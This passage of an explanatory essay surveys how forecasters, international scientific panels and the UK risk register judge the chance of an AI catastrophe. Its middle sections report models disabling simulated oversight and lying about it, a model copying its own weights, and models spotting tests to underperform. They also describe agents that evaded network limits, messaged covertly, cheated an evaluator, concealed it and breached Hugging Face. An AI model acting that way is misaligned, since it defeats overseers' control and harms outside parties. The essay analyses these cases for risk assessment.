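In *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested another reason for the stalemate. Many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before and had to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions, so they may never have had time to understand each other. The institute's next study tested that idea.

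### Eight weeks on AI alone

In April and May 2023, the institute held eight weeks of follow-up discussions on AI alone between eleven people concerned about the risk and eleven sceptics. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The organisers chose the two groups because their views were far apart, so neither group's median represents experts or superforecasters in general.

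In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked both groups for the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. They defined the term much more narrowly than usual, as either extinction or a collapse in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless in a booming economy run by machines would not have counted, so someone who expected one could give a low answer and still be very worried.

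The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change not to the sceptics but to policymakers and the public beginning to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Alexander's explanation found little support. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and Rosenberg and colleagues judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position omitted the first point in that group's own account, which was that many things have to go right for humanity to survive and some of them seem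 unlikely. The omission matters because multiplying probabilities along a long chain of events gives a small risk if disaster requires the whole chain, but a small chance of survival if survival requires it.

### Looking for cruxes

Participants spent much of the eight weeks looking for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds, and preferred ones that would resolve by 2030. For each candidate, they estimated how likely the event in question was and what they would think about AI risk if it did or didn't happen.

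Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative question with a concerned participant who starts at 25% and thinks some event is 20% likely. If it happens, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates have to average out at the original one:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If they didn't, the participant would already have a reason to change the 25%. So a large shift in one direction must either be unlikely or be balanced by the chance of an equally large shift in the other.

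One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments for AI risk, but a real demonstration would increase their concern. The concerned group would worry less if years went by without one. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress, which people debate far more often, looked like weaker cruxes.

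Evidence may still matter to both camps, even though no single question was expected to close most of the gap between them. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if one were, the two sides would already disagree less. Several questions together might close more of the gap, but the participants did not estimate how the answers would be correlated. The concerned group's most informative questions were mostly about progress in alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds.

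### Where the camps agreed

Both groups expected very capable AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

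The late date helps explain why the sceptics' 30% for a wider range of disasters over 1,000 years is close to the concerned group's 40%. The sceptics thought AI could do terrible damage, but they spread the danger over many centuries, and some of it involved outcomes that the question about 2100 left out, such as average wellbeing below 4 out of 10. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

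The remaining disagreement was about starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that an advanced AI could easily kill everyone. The concerned group started from what has often happened when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans drove large mammals extinct on most continents. They also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments than the sceptics did. Eight more weeks of discussion would probably not have changed much, because each side already knew most of the other's arguments and weighed them differently.

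### A panel that answers every month

A single tournament can't show whether opinion is changing. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that economists have regularly recorded professional forecasters' expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s, and he wanted a similar record for existential risk. In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. At its launch the panel had 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy), plus 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

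LEAP is closer to a repeated survey than to the 2022 tournament, since panellists don't debate in teams. But they explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute can score the questions as they resolve. Panellists can disagree a great deal, which a LEAP median doesn't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between people and the rest from each person's own uncertainty.

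The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included the catastrophe question. Panellists estimated the risk under different scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' unconditional estimates.

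| Median expert's chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

According to the institute's summary, rapid progress multiplies the risk by roughly five. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow scenario.

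In Wave 9, the median expert also gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. These forecasts are easy to confuse with those for a global catastrophe, which today would have to kill over 800 million people, but an industrial accident could meet the lower threshold. Forecasters mostly expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that it would happen by 2035 if it happened at all, which makes the overall chance by 2035 roughly 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters.

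The institute has since put similar questions to AI models. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than double the experts' figures. The institute says that a model had by then matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark, so these forecasts deserve some attention. But they are not independent evidence, because the models were trained on human writing that includes many arguments and published estimates about this risk. The models also disagreed, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

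### The 23% that wasn't a probability

To turn LEAP's conditional figures into an overall risk, a reader needs a probability for each scenario. The panel seemed to have supplied one for rapid progress by 2030. When the institute published LEAP's first results in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert gave that scenario a 23% chance.

The experts had answered a different question, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, showed from the original wording. They were asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for the world at the end of 2030, so they were predicting how a vote would split. Suppose one expert is certain that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast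 that everyone will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 23%, though the first thinks a majority for "rapid" is impossible and the second thinks it has a 23% chance.

The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report, which now gives the 23% as the expected share of panellists. The confusion arose because the question asked people to forecast other people's judgements, a method Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had proposed for questions with no clear outcome. Organisers can score these forecasts, but readers can easily mistake them for forecasts of the event itself.

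The critic also pointed out that panellists had to choose the best match from the scenarios on offer, and that even the slow one included AI so capable that the critic called it nearly, or even fully, artificial general intelligence. Anyone who expected less than that still had to answer "slow". The label "slow progress" therefore suggests much less capable AI than the scenario describes, so it helps to read the full scenario before deciding how much weight to give it.

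### From the scenarios to an overall risk

Suppose a reader gives slow progress a weight of 30%, moderate progress 45% and rapid progress 25%. These weights are assumptions. The institute's summary of Wave 9 has no catastrophe figure for moderate progress, so assume 5%, which lies between the other two. The chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 is then

0.30 × 2% + 0.45 × 5% + 0.25 × 10% = 5.35%

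The guess for the moderate scenario doesn't change the total very much, which stays between 4% and 7.6% for any value from 2% to 10%. The result is also close to the experts' unconditional median of 5%. That is reassuring, but it doesn't prove the weights right, since many other sets of weights would give about the same result. Group medians don't have to fit the formula exactly either, because the middle expert may be a different person on each question.

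A reader who finds rapid progress much more likely might give it 70%, with 20% for moderate and 10% for slow, which raises the total to 8.2%. Even someone certain of rapid progress would get only 10%. So to reach an estimate of 25% or 50%, a reader would have to disagree with the median expert about what happens once such systems exist, the same point that divided the two camps in 2023.

Wave 8, from April and May 2026, needs a similar conversion. In its summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) says that most experts expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. AGI here means a commercial system that beats a strong professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. But 2050 is the median date only if AGI arrives this century, and the median expert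 gave that an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. (Strictly, this is the chance that most of the panel will agree by then that AGI exists.)

Other summaries of forecasts have also caused problems. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) to the institute's short account of Wave 5. That account called superforecasters the most bullish group on how soon AI would beat them at forecasting, but Good Judgment says the full report "tells a very different story". Good Judgment has a commercial interest in how superforecasters compare with AI, but readers can easily check its complaint against the report. The institute's September post also says Amodei estimated a 25% chance of human extinction, but his figure was for things going "really, really badly".

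### Has the gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed?

The gap between experts and superforecasters on the speed of AI progress has almost disappeared. In LEAP's fourth wave, the two groups mostly gave similar forecasts, and where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. By the eighth wave, superforecasters expected slightly faster progress on some questions. Their median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2047. They expected that by 2028 AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, two years earlier than the experts' median.

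The superforecasters had also changed their views more than the experts had. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards score 7 and the rise of humans scores 10. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between the two groups shrank by more than half in nine months.

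The Forecasting Research Institute's Wave 9 summary gives the superforecasters' median for the smaller harm event but only the experts' medians for a global catastrophe. The September post compares the AI models only with the experts. Wave 10, in June and July 2026, covered benefits such as longer lives and fewer deaths from malaria, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, and did not repeat the question about catastrophe. The best available comparison is therefore between LEAP's experts and both groups from 2022.

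| Median chance by 2100 | 2022 domain experts | 2022 superforecasters | 2026 LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5% |
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 10% |

On overall risk, the LEAP experts' estimates are much closer to those of the 2022 superforecasters than to those of the 2022 experts. On AI risk they fall in between, at less than half the 2022 experts' estimate. This is probably because the institute asked a different kind of expert, since four years of rapid AI progress are unlikely to have made experts so much less worried about an AI catastrophe. It recruited the 2022 group for its knowledge of existential risks, while LEAP draws more broadly on computer science, economics, industry and policy. If so, the old gap was partly between specialists in existential risk and everyone else, and a broader panel would shrink it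 even if nobody had changed their mind.

The superforecasters' catastrophe figures are missing, and they can't be inferred from the group's new agreement with experts about progress. In 2023 the sceptics and the concerned group gave almost the same probability of powerful AI by 2100, yet their estimates of existential catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold. The superforecasters' higher figure for the smaller harm event is also weak evidence of their views on catastrophe, because someone can expect AI to cause a disaster that kills fifty people and also expect governments to react before anything worse happens. Some panellists gave roughly that argument in Wave 9. We therefore don't know whether the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe is now near 5%, which would close the gap with LEAP's experts, or still near 2%, which would mean the two groups agree about how fast AI will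 advance but not about how deadly it will be.

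## How international scientific panels judge the risk

Two international scientific panels reported on advanced AI in 2026, and neither gave a probability that AI will kill or disempower humanity. Forecasters in a tournament have to give a number however thin the evidence is, but panel members summarise published research and can leave a question open when the research doesn't settle it. The panels' reports are more useful for checking which parts of the argument for catastrophic risk are based on things that people have already observed.

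### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared scientific account of what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. The result was the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report.

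Governments nominate people to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* but don't control the text. The panel has one nominee each from 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD, according to the report's summary page (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The nominees give only technical feedback. A team of more than 30 writers decides what goes in, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the report, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helps run the secretariat. The writers make no specific policy recommendations, so governments that want different things can use the same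 text.

On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas. They define loss of control strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require all of the following: the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives the systems the opportunity.

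The evidence on ability came mostly from laboratories. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In another test, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. But models that behaved like this usually failed in basic ways or were caught. The models lost track of long tasks and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Bengio and colleagues think the evidence still isn't enough to tell whether such behaviour would lead to a real loss of control as systems improve.

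International scientific panels describe expert opinion on the likelihood of catastrophe as varying "greatly". Some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. This description would fit a 50–50 split as well as a 95–5 split. Surveys are better for showing how many experts hold each view, because their organisers count the answers.

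The chapter also leaves out "passive" loss of control, a route to disaster that many people worry about, in which people gradually hand over their decisions to AI. It covers only the "active" kind, in which AI systems undermine oversight. Parts of the passive problem come up under human autonomy, where the evidence is mainly about weaker critical thinking and emotional dependence on chatbots.

### What changed after the first edition

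The first edition, from January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second drops these to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It adds capability forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for AI progress to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. The narrower scope partly explains why a reader who compares the two editions may get the impression that scientists have become more worried about extreme risks.

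Other changes reflect new evidence. In early 2025, AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person up to ten minutes. A year later, they could complete some that take about half an hour. Models had also become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release. The team published two interim updates in late 2025 because, its members wrote in an opinion piece, the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report" (quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). The second edition uses evidence published before December 2025, so its half-hour figure is now long out of date.

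The most visible dissent came from the United States, which backed the first edition but not the second. Bengio said that American officials commented on drafts and then declined to sign the final version. It isn't clear whether they objected to the content or were withdrawing from another international agreement, so their refusal is weak evidence about the science. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors "differ on some points", but the introduction doesn't identify the people or the points.

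### The UN panel and its July report

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. Secretary-General António Guterres promised every member state "rigorous, independent scientific insight" (Euronews, 2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the selection covered 140 countries and that the members come from all five UN regions. They include computer scientists, doctors, economists, a philosopher, and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN has no right to review or approve their findings.

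Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes that the panel's mandate excludes military AI. This is a serious gap in assessing catastrophic risk, since armies may be among the first to hand dangerous decisions to machines.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks and released it on 1 July 2026. The panel warns that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". It says evidence is growing that agents already do so, and that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also warns that the gap between AI's abilities and society's ability to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

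Someone who puts the risk of disaster at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 50% can agree that no guarantee exists, so that sentence contradicts only people who claim that the problem is solved. The two statements that follow it are more informative, because researchers could show them to be false, for example by demonstrating a reliable method of control. The panel doesn't define "catastrophic outcomes", and its first example is amateurs using AI for fraud, cyberattacks or biotechnology. Readers would therefore be wrong to treat the phrase as a forecast of human extinction, or of a global catastrophe in the forecasters' sense.

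### The breach of Hugging Face

Three weeks after the July report, OpenAI disclosed an incident that tested both panels' conclusions. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI had intended to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published on 21 September.

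Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and its investigators linked it to the breach the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

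OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that the agents' behaviour was misaligned. It attributes the behaviour partly to reduced safeguards, which OpenAI used because the tests were supposed to measure what the models could do. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board came from those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. OpenAI also admits to a human failure. One of its teams had seen some of the forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was.

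In the press release for its brief *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers two interpretations. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards aren't keeping pace with capabilities. The panel's more serious concern is that companies' current training methods may give agents "goals of their own" and teach them to break safety rules on purpose and hide it. Bengio added that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had all come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

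Under the heading "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI", Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* for separating what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted, and what Hugging Face confirmed. On this view, sceptics can see the incident as no more than a company running capable hacking software in a poorly secured environment and the software getting out.

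Weak security explains how the agents escaped, but not why they tried to. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems beyond a task's limits and to communicate without permission became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack went ahead. Better security would have contained these tendencies without removing them, so the incident supports part of the panel's more serious interpretation.

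OpenAI's account gives less support to the phrase "goals of their own", because most of the activity it describes was an attempt to pass the assigned test by cheating. Some agents drifted from their tasks and began collecting access and passwords for the group. That is closer to an independent goal, but it also grew out of the test. Even if training taught these agents to break rules, it doesn't follow that they wanted anything lasting. This matters because an agent with lasting goals might have a reason to resist after its task ends, while an agent that was only cheating has no obvious reason to.

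The outside evidence is also incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Readers depend largely on OpenAI for what happened during training in May and June, the period that matters most for the argument about goals.

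By the strict definition, the July incident did not overturn the February finding that current systems can't cause a loss of control, because people stopped the agents and took their systems back. The UN panel's looser definition requires only that people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The incident comes much closer to meeting that definition, because the agents attacked an outside company for days before OpenAI realised it. The incident also makes some of the supporting evidence from February out of date. Bengio and colleagues had written that sustained autonomous operation was not yet feasible and that worrying behaviour was rudimentary and mostly confined to laboratories. Five months later, a group of agents kept up an attack in real systems for several days.

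### Why neither panel gives a percentage

Both panels could have asked their members for estimates, as survey organisers do, but neither did. Bengio and colleagues come closest to explaining why in their list of gaps in the evidence. Researchers lack detailed models of how a loss of control would unfold, and they don't know how dangerous abilities might combine or at what level those abilities would become a serious threat. Experts also disagree about how capable AI will become, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. A panel would have to take a position on all of these questions to give a single figure.

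Neither panel objects to numbers in principle. The February report includes forecasts of AI capabilities, which will prove right or wrong within a few years. According to the UN transcript of the July launch, Bengio said that nobody knows what AI will be able to do even six months ahead, and that decision-makers should prepare for several plausible scenarios. The September brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control either, and the panel warns against treating that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

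Journalists often compare the UN panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has dealt with the same problem for decades. The IPCC has its authors express uncertainty in two ways. They rate their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", depending on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. When the evidence lets them estimate a probability, they also use fixed terms for likelihood.

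| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

In 2021, the IPCC concluded with high confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would "likely" warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C in the long run. Temperature records, evidence from past climates and tested physical models support that range. The IPCC is much more cautious about the most extreme outcomes. In the same report, it gave no likelihood for a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100, and said only that it could not rule one out if emissions were very high, because scientists understand ice sheets too poorly. A loss of control over AI is more like this extreme sea-level rise than the warming range.

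The confidence scale would still make the AI reports clearer. The February edition might give high confidence to the finding that systems of late 2025 could not cause a loss of control, since researchers had tested many of the relevant abilities and found them insufficient. The claim that future systems will cause one would get low confidence, because the evidence is indirect and experts disagree. Readers could then see which conclusions were well supported, though they would still have no numerical probability for the disaster itself.

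A panel could also publish the spread of its members' personal estimates without endorsing any of them. That would at least show whether "varies greatly" means a range from 1% to 10% or from 0% to 90%. But newspapers would probably report the average as the panel's finding, as they did with the AI Impacts survey.

Another difference is that governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown the findings later but invites bargaining over the wording. Bengio mentioned this "political wrangling" at the launch and said that people who had seen it advised the UN panel to keep science and policy apart. A reporter objected that the IPCC spent decades describing the science and "it didn't work". Bengio answered that a separate UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, exists to discuss what to do, and that truth "gets distorted" when it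 mixes with preferences.

### The evidence dilemma

Both panels use the term "evidence dilemma" for the position of governments that must decide before the science is clear. Governments that act early, on weak evidence, may entrench rules that don't work or that do harm, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm from AI may come first. Bengio and colleagues give both risks every time they explain the term, while the UN panel's executive summary mentions only that by the time the evidence exists, "it might be too late". Ressa mentioned both risks at the launch, where she said that policy fails when governments wait for evidence and also when they act without it.

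A rough calculation shows how quickly evidence about AI can become outdated. Bengio told reporters that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years. The UN panel cites research in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If a study takes t months and the doubling time is d months, that length grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) before the results appear. For an 18-month study, the factor is about 6 at the slower rate and about 23 at the faster one. Even a well-conducted study may therefore describe systems that few people still use.

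The dilemma is most serious for irreversible harms. If a rule against AI-generated scams proves too weak, a government can tighten it after the first victims complain. But if people permanently lost control of AI, the loss itself might be the only evidence that would convince every sceptic. The same reasoning could justify early action against almost any imagined danger, though, so it can't show on its own that this one deserves priority. It helps to ask what less severe warning signs should appear first if the danger is real. The Hugging Face breach is one such sign, because researchers had warned of such behaviour and it then occurred at a scale that people could contain.

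Governments and companies can ease the dilemma with "if-then" commitments, in which they decide now what they will do if a test reveals a certain ability. This lets them put off burdensome measures until there is a specific reason for them. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, typically built on such commitments. But a model that recognises the test and underperforms won't trigger the commitment, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts.

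### Does consensus hide disagreement?

When forty people must agree on a text, they tend to leave out whatever some of them can't accept. Ressa presented this as a strength. She said in the United Nations briefing that the report is "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She also called it "the minimum we all agree on", but the report's disclaimer describes only a broad consensus and adds that no member has to endorse every point.

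Negotiation presumably removes reassuring claims as well as alarming ones, so the report is probably not the floor she describes. A member who thinks loss of control is a fantasy would have had as much trouble getting that into the text as a member who thinks it is probable. The result is closer to the middle of the group's views than to the bottom, and the true risk could be lower or higher than the report suggests.

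The panels can reply that they report disagreement, at least in general terms, and include people who disagree. The February edition's senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction, and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer the AI Impacts survey because he found many of its questions alarmist. The report is more credible because both men were willing to advise on it. But their involvement is better evidence for its descriptions of current systems than for its statements about the future, where writers can satisfy both sides with words such as "could" and "plausible".

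### One scientist on both panels

Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, and he has warned publicly about extreme risks from AI for years. At least two others, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the report and members of the panel. The two bodies' ideas also overlap. The three conditions that Bengio listed after the Hugging Face breach are the three factors that organise the February chapter on loss of control, and both bodies describe the policy problem as an evidence dilemma.

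There are good reasons to doubt that Bengio's opinions drive both reports. More than 30 people wrote the first, with over 100 experts involved in some way, and the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN panel, most of whom had never worked together. Bengio also takes care to separate his roles. When Transformer asked him in February whether researchers could solve alignment in time, he said "I really don't know", speaking as a researcher rather than as chair.

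These replies make it less likely that either report simply repeats Bengio's views, but the reports are still not independent of each other, because the panels share leaders and concepts and rely on much of the same published research. A reader persuaded by one report should therefore become only slightly more confident on finding that the other agrees. The UN panel adds most where it brought in new people or evidence, as it did with its economists, its members from poorer countries and its brief on the breach.

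### How to read a panel's report

Statements about what researchers observed, what they project and what experts dispute often appear in the same paragraph and in the same tone. It is especially useful to tell them apart, so the table sorts six statements from the two panels into these three kinds.

| Statement | Type | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight (February) | Observed in a laboratory | Shows that it can happen, but not how often it would without that instruction |
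| Agents broke into parts of two companies' systems (September) | Observed in real systems | Shows that such behaviour can do real damage, here with reduced safeguards |
| Agents will soon complete programming tasks that take people days or weeks (July) | Projected | Holds only if the recent trend continues |
| Poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" (July) | Projected | Gives no size, date or probability |
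| Loss of control could end in human extinction (February) | Disputed | Some experts find it plausible and others don't; the report doesn't count them |
| Training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own (September) | Disputed as a reading of the breach | OpenAI's account supports learned rule-breaking more clearly than lasting goals |

Statements that a danger has not been ruled out need extra care, because they look like evidence of that danger. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. The test results were a good reason for caution, but they did not show that the models would have helped.

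Readers should also look at the report itself, not just the press release. The UN panel says in its September release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", but it says more soberly on its page for the brief that stopping the agents doesn't demonstrate that humans will keep control of more capable ones. Readers should check the date of the evidence too. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises on its *Preliminary Report* page that the next annual report will be ready in time for a meeting in May 2027. The figures in the July edition run only to May 2026, so they will be a year old by then.

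## How national governments judge the risk

A government has to decide how much to spend on preventing an AI disaster, even if scientific panels leave the probability open. Governments already make such decisions about floods, epidemics and terrorism, and some publish the scores behind them. The British government scores the likelihood and impact of 87 dangers, from heatwaves to attacks on satellites, but it gives no such score for a loss of control over AI.

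### How a risk register works

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal security assessment. Its main readers are people who plan for emergencies in public bodies, businesses and charities. For each danger, officials first describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the danger, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. For a new pandemic, the scenario is a disease that makes up to half the population ill.

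Officials then judge how likely the scenario is to happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats can change much faster. They place the likelihood in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% or above 25%. They also score the impact from 1 to 5, based on the most severe effects across seven areas, such as human welfare, the economy and security. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition, the department responsible for a danger does the scoring, and panels of experts challenge the results.

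The pandemic scenario has an impact score of 5 and a likelihood of 5–25% over five years. If the yearly risk is constant, that is 1% to 5.6% a year, or 23% to 76% over 25 years. Planners can work with this wide range because they have past pandemics to learn from, and hospitals need much the same stockpiles whether the risk is 5% or 25%.

### Why AI fits the register badly

With AI, officials would have to settle the dispute over how likely extinction is before they could take the first step, writing the scenario whose probability they are supposed to judge. Someone who puts AI-caused extinction at one in a million would leave it out as a highly unlikely extreme, while someone who puts it at 50% would make it the main scenario.

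The short horizon also leaves out most of the risk that some experts expect from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 and 5% by 2100, so a five-year window would capture only about 6% of the risk these experts see this century. Planners can wait for the next edition to address a pandemic because the risk will be roughly the same, but waiting that long might leave too little time to prepare for AI.

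Even so, 0.3% is large enough for the register, where it belongs in the second-lowest band. The impact score would be 5, the highest on the scale, but a national power cut also scores 5. A reader of the register therefore couldn't tell a danger that might kill everyone from one that would leave the country without electricity for days.

It isn't clear which time horizon officials should use. A rogue AI system might behave like an attacker, which suggests two years, but it could do harm without any human intending it, which suggests five. If people instead gradually hand over their decisions to AI, the disaster may not happen on any particular day, and officials would have no event to assign a five-year probability to.

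New entries in the register also tend to follow real events. The 2026 edition has one on digital failures that builds on the global IT outage of July 2024, and another on cyberattacks against water systems that reflects reported attacks. This approach is sensible for dangers that cause small incidents before large ones, but poor for unprecedented dangers. The government published the register on 14 July 2026, two days before Hugging Face announced the breach that turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents. A scenario based on that breach, such as AI agents disabling a hospital network, would now fit the register's method quite well, but readers would learn very little from it about the risk of extinction.

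### Where the UK puts AI instead

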